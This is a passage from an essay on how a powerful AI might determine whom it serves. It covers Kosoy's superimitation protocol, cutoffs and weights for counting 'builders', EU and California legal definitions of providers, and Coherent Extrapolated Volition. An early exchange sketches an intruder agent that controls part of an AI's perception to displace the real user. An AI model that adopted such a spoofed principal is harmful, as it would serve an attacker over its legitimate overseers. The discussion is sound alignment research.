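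Soto also doubted that the AI could filter out every misleading hypothesis, even with a model of human psychology. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the model or the filtering was necessary. Soto then asked about an agent that controls part of what the AI perceives and uses this to form a tighter causal loop with the AI than the real user has. If the AI takes the causally closest agent to be its user, it would choose this agent over the real user.

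Kosoy answered that being closest would not be enough, because any agent inside the threshold would count as a user and the AI would discard any hypothesis with several users or none. Soto suggested that an intruder might get inside the threshold while pushing the real user out. Kosoy replied that the intruder still has to reproduce everything the AI can see, including the user's replies, so it can't slow the user's loop much without contradicting the evidence. Soto pointed out that the AI is uncertain about small details, so an intruder could add tiny delays. Kosoy replied that if the information takes "a little longer to arrive", the user will still be inside the threshold.

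This is a good answer if the designer leaves some margin. She was more concerned about an intruder whose imitation of the user is too crude to register as an agent. The AI might then have to accept rough copies of people as possible users, and the designer would also have to decide how rough is acceptable.

The rule also causes a problem when there is no intruder. If two engineers are at the terminal when the AI starts, the true hypothesis has two users, so the AI discards it and has to rely on false ones.

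### Later versions

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. It is now called Computational Superimitation, or COSI, and the underlying theory has become Formal Computational Realism. A *superimitator* takes another agent's policy, infers its goals and pursues them much more effectively than the original agent could. For each hypothesis, the AI:

1. identifies all the agents;
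2. identifies the user among them;
3. discards the hypothesis if it has no user or more than one;
4. infers the user's utility function.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user. Kosoy describes this as the simplest version and suggests adding a bargaining step between the possible users.

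The outline's basic procedure no longer includes a step for finding precursors, meaning everyone who could have prevented the AI. The AI "wakes up in a room with the user" and recognizes the user by the short, tight causal loop between the two during its early history. It imitates only the user's past self, from before it began to influence them, so it has no incentive to change what they want.

The protocol assumes a single user, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader". In a footnote, Kosoy speculates that the extension might not be needed, because the AI could arrange cooperation between all the agents who could have affected the creation of this AI or a similar one. These agents sound much like the original list of precursors, and would again include the regulator and the neighbour.

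Kosoy now leads research at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Kosoy's undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, calls Physicalist Superimitation "one candidate approach". The laboratory's listed priorities are the theory of learning, agents that reason about their own thinking, and interactions between several agents. Kosoy announced papers on decision-making in April 2025 and on online learning in June 2025. Kosoy has written that CORAL hopes to build a superintelligent AI based on COSI or a descendant of it. CORAL would do this only after much more theory, extensive checks of the assumptions and experiments on smaller models, and only if other projects were about to produce unaligned AI and refused to pause.

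### Theorems and conjectures

Kosoy and Appel have proved several results, all for finite models, about the test for whether a program is running. The 80 per cent in the lamp example follows from one of them. Another shows that describing the physical world in finer detail can reveal more running programs but never hides one that was already certain to be running.

The results for identifying what an agent wants are weaker. Kosoy conjectured that if an agent is ideal in a certain sense, its behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. According to a later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. The original physicalist theory also required an agent to consider more running programs at least as good as fewer. This meant that the destruction of the universe was always the worst possible outcome, although people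 can easily imagine worse. Kosoy has since reported a solution that seems satisfactory.

The argument that the AI would share the user's view of the world depends on what Kosoy calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. According to this conjecture, two agents of the right kind, in the same universe, with similar starting beliefs and most of the same evidence, will reach similar conclusions. Kosoy is not sure that humans are agents of the right kind, but if they are and the conjecture is true, the AI should not settle on an account of its situation that the user would reject.

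No one has yet proved that the protocol finds the right user, let alone the people who built the AI. In 2023 Kosoy called it an informal model and planned to develop a rigorous toy version, then one with realistic assumptions.

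## Cutoffs, weights and stipulated lists

Kosoy's method for finding a user needs a time limit and a threshold of mutual information, and every graded measure of contribution needs a minimum score for counting someone as a builder. Somebody has to choose these numbers, but that alone doesn't make them arbitrary.

Many countries let people vote at 18. The exact age is somewhat arbitrary, since 17 or 19 would work about as well. But five-year-olds are clearly too young to vote and forty-year-olds are clearly old enough, so there is a good reason to draw a line somewhere in between. A rule that let only people taller than 1.7 metres vote would be more seriously arbitrary. Height has nothing to do with judgement, so moving the line would not improve the rule.

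A cutoff for builders is like the voting age if the measure ranks every clear builder above every clear non-builder and the cutoff falls between the two groups. Degree of responsibility and Shapley shares both rank the ancestor A at least as high as the engineers. They therefore mix the two groups, which makes a cutoff on either measure like the height rule.

### Vagueness

"Builder" would be a vague word even if we could measure each person's contribution perfectly. We could line people up, starting with Ann, so that each person spent one minute less on the AI than the person in front, and the last person is somebody who once held a door open for her. One minute never seems enough to turn a builder into a non-builder. But if it never is, and Ann built the AI, then so did the person who held the door. Philosophers have discussed puzzles of this form since ancient Greece, usually with grains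 of sand and a heap.

On the theory Timothy Williamson defended in 1994, there is an exact minute at which people stop being builders, but nobody can find out which. An AI that accepted this would give each doubtful person a probability of being a builder. On Kit Fine's 1975 theory, there are many acceptable ways to make "builder" precise. Ann counts as a builder under all of them and the person at the door under none, while there is no fact about whether people in the middle are builders. Degree theories allow "she is a builder" to be, say, 60 per cent true, which suggests giving people weights.

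None of these theories gives a usable cutoff. Even the border between clear and doubtful cases is hard to place, since "clearly a builder" is vague too. The theories also all assume a correct ranking of contributors, which most causal measures don't provide.

### Cutting at the largest gap

We can avoid choosing a number by ranking everybody and drawing the line where the scores drop most. Suppose we score people by the hours they worked on the AI. The lead researcher L worked 5,000 hours, the engineers E1 and E2 worked 3,000 and 2,600, a data labeller worked 200, and a caterer worked 10. The largest drop is the 2,400 hours between E2 and the labeller, so the builders are L, E1 and E2.

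That looks right, but it depends on comparing the scores by subtraction. If we compare ratios, E2 worked 13 times as long as the labeller, but the labeller worked 20 times as long as the caterer, so the largest drop comes after the labeller, who now counts as a builder. If we square the hours, on the theory that long service deserves extra weight, the largest drop comes right after L.

| Method | Where the largest gap falls | Builders |
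|---|---|---|
| Differences in hours | Below E2 | L, E1, E2 |
| Ratios of hours | Below the labeller | L, E1, E2, the labeller |
| Differences in squared hours | Below L | L |
| Differences in hours, with one more engineer | Below L | L |

The last row adds a part-time engineer who worked 1,400 hours. This splits the 2,400-hour gap into two gaps of 1,200 hours, so the largest gap is now the 2,000 hours between L and E1. E1 and E2 stop counting as builders because the lab hired someone else. Anyone who wanted them off the list could make such a hire on purpose.

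A ranking gives only an order. To compare gaps, we also need a scale with meaningful distances, which most measures of causal contribution lack. In the later version of degree of responsibility, the ancestor and the lead researcher score 1, the engineers, investors and F1 score 1/2, and each of the 1,000 raters scores 1/101. If we subtract scores, the gap between 1 and 1/2 is slightly larger than the gap between 1/2 and 1/101 (0.50 against 0.49), so only the ancestor and the lead researcher are builders. If we divide them, the second gap is much larger, so everyone with a positive score except the raters is a builder.

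A gap in contributions deserves some trust if it remains under any reasonable change of scale and after a few more people are added. If six people worked on an AI full time for two years and nobody else gave it more than an hour, almost any method would draw the line between those six and everyone else. A large lab, with its part-timers, contractors and former staff, is unlikely to have a gap like that.

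### Weighting everyone

We could also draw no line and instead weight everybody in the causal history by their contribution. One advantage is that a small error in somebody's score then makes only a small difference to the result.

The problem is that so many people have tiny weights. Suppose 1,000 builders have a weight of 1 each and 100 billion other people have a weight of one millionth each. The builders' weights add up to 1,000 and the others' to 100,000, which is a hundred times as much.

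The figure of 100 billion is about right. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people have been born, though no demographic data exist for more than 99 per cent of human existence. Random Lives' blog post *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the bureau's method, and notes that estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from 1 million to 20 million. But even if the true total were a tenth as large, the others would outweigh the builders by more than ten to one.

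The builders have more than half the total weight only if the other 117 billion people have an average weight below 1 in 117 million. That average has to be below about 1 in 12 billion for the builders to have 99 per cent.

We can also work out how quickly weights must fall along a family tree. Suppose a builder has a weight of 1 and each generation further back has *r* times the weight of the one after it. The number of places in the tree doubles each time, so the ancestors' total weight is

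2*r* + (2*r*)² + (2*r*)³ + … = 2*r*/(1 − 2*r*)

provided that *r* is less than 1/2. If *r* is exactly 1/2, each generation weighs as much as the builder, and forty generations outweigh the builder by forty to one. If *r* is 1/4, all the ancestors together weigh exactly as much as the builder. If *r* is 1/10, the builder keeps 80 per cent of the total. Counting each ancestor only once, however many places they fill, would reduce the ancestors' share somewhat.

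Weights that fall with time or with generations don't discount people who are alive now. There are about 8 billion of them, and at a weight of one millionth each, they together outweigh the builders by eight to one, even if the dead are given no weight.

Whether the others would outvote the builders depends on how much they agree with each other. Suppose the AI has to choose between two plans and the builders all prefer the first. If the other 117 billion people each tossed a coin to choose, one side would typically lead by a few hundred thousand people, whose combined weight is less than a single builder's, so the builders would win easily. But if 50.5 per cent of the others preferred the second plan, their lead would have a combined weight of 1,170 and the builders would lose. People who share a religion or a way of life do not form their opinions independently, so a lean of this size is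 very likely.

A designer could make the weights fall steeply enough to prevent this, but only by deciding first who should dominate.

### How the law does it

Legislators often need to identify who is responsible for an AI, and they do it by stipulation. The European Union's AI Act defines the *provider* of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, as a person or body that develops it or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover some specific cases. A company that has another company develop a model and then markets it is the provider. A company that uploads its model to somebody else's website is still the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator.

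Companies also modify each other's models. The Commission considers a company to be the provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ for others.

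The Commission chose a third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data. It uses a fraction because larger models need more computation for the same change. These reasons support a threshold near a third, but they don't show that a quarter would be wrong. The fraction is a proxy for something harder to measure, as an age of 18 is for maturity. The Commission likewise treats training with more than 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much computation went into it.

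California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, regulates *frontier developers*. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these are people who have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million have extra obligations. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also counts computing power that the developer only intends to use, so somebody can be a frontier developer before the model exists. A state department must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions.

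These laws assign duties to companies, such as publishing documents and assessing risks, and some carry heavy penalties. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the Commission can fine model providers up to 3 per cent of their global turnover or €15 million. For this purpose, it matters more that somebody always answers to the regulator than that they built the model. Suppose a lab supplies a model to a firm outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but the firm builds it into a product and sells it there. The Commission then treats the firm as the provider, even if the firm trained nothing.

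In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish being a cause of an outcome from having a role with duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible. They use the NESS test to identify causes and accept that it includes a great many people, because being a cause is not enough to make anyone liable or blameworthy. "Provider" is a role in this sense, and a company can take it on by putting its name on a product, without anyone having to trace the product's causal history.

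An AI could not easily use these definitions. If it were told to serve its provider, it would be serving a company, whose directors, shareholders and engineers may want different things. It would still have to choose among them, which is the original problem with fewer candidates.

A designer could write a more detailed definition, such as "everyone who worked on this project for at least six months before training ended". This excludes the ancestor without a theory of causation, and a cutoff of six months is about as defensible as a cutoff of a third. But it openly depends on the designer's judgement, which the causal tests were supposed to replace. Unlike California's definitions, it might also be impossible to correct. If the AI accepts changes only from its builders, and the definition leaves out half the team, that half cannot correct it.

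### Counting all of humanity

If every list of builders has these problems, perhaps the AI should serve everyone. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky held that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else".

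Yudkowsky argued for this by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were about to build such an AI and sincerely wanted not to ruin the future. Neither side could expect to persuade the other to build an AI that served only people like themselves, but each could advise the other to include everyone. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting conditions, which they would have if it served only its builders.

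"All of humanity" needs a boundary too. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defends counting everyone now alive, because this is a simple line to agree on and includes everybody who could object to being left out. If living people would on reflection want to include the dead or protect animals, the AI will do so anyway. Some cases are doubtful, such as frozen patients whom doctors might one day revive, but nearly everyone who has ever lived is either clearly alive or clearly dead. The boundary is therefore like the voting age, but with far fewer people near the line.

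A commenter on the same page doubts that the line is so obvious. A rich person might propose weighting people by their current influence, a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights would take influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, which seems unlikely to prevent a conflict. The objection is fair if the aim is only to keep the peace, because these people are best able to stop the project. It is weaker against the argument from fairness.

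What people want might also be bad. Yudkowsky worried that 80 per cent of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and might for example vote to let people torture artificial minds. How disagreements are settled can make this worse. According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg objected to a bargaining scheme in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if no agreement is reached. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For the other 99 per cent, failing to agree is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Since that is worse than nothing, they would give up almost everything to avoid it.

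Arbital's safeguard against selfish majorities gives the builders a say again. Before acting on humanity's wishes, the AI would extrapolate the wishes of everyone who contributed to the project and let them approve or reject the result. Their votes would be weighted, perhaps by how much each person did, how much they could have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. The AI would therefore still need a list of contributors and a way to grade them, but the stakes would be lower because the contributors could only say yes or no.

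Others would replace humanity with a smaller group. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* suggests Nobel Prize winners, excluding Peace Prize winners, partly because scanning 7 billion brains may be impractical. It rejects the programming team as "too arbitrary" to win support. One reply points out that extrapolation already makes everyone cleverer, and that great science is no evidence of good character. Building an AI isn't obviously evidence of good character either, so anyone who wants an AI to serve its builders in particular needs another reason, such as that they are the ones who can correct its mistakes.

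### When the line matters

If the candidates all want the same thing, it makes no difference where the list ends. Suppose that 1,000 people are clearly builders, that another 300 are doubtful, and that the AI chooses between two plans by majority vote. If 700 of the clear builders prefer the first plan, it wins even if all 300 doubtful people oppose it, by 700 votes to 600. If only 550 of them prefer it, the doubtful people can reverse the result. In general, if a fraction *p* of *n* clear builders prefer a plan, then *b* doubtful people cannot defeat it as long as

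*n*(2*p* − 1) > *b*

An AI could apply Fine's theory of vagueness by working out what to do under every acceptable list of builders and going ahead whenever the answer is the same. When the answers differ, it could wait and ask. Similarly, when humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. To call a programmer, the AI needs to identify only one person who is clearly a programmer, which is much easier than finding them all.

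A commenter on *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* predicts that extrapolating from their own brain would give the same ultimate answers as a wider extrapolation. If so, it would hardly matter whether the AI served its builders, all of humanity or a single stranger. The commenter on Arbital is less hopeful about such agreement, because many people care about what happens beyond their own lives, and satisfying one person's preferences about the world uses resources that another person wants for something else.

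An AI's builders probably agree that it should not kill anyone, but they are less likely to agree about who should get the profits or when to release it. An investor who is running out of money may want to sell access at once, while the engineers want another six months of tests. It is unclear whether investors count as builders, and they would mostly vote the same way, so counting them could decide the outcome. Both sides would know beforehand which list of builders favored them.
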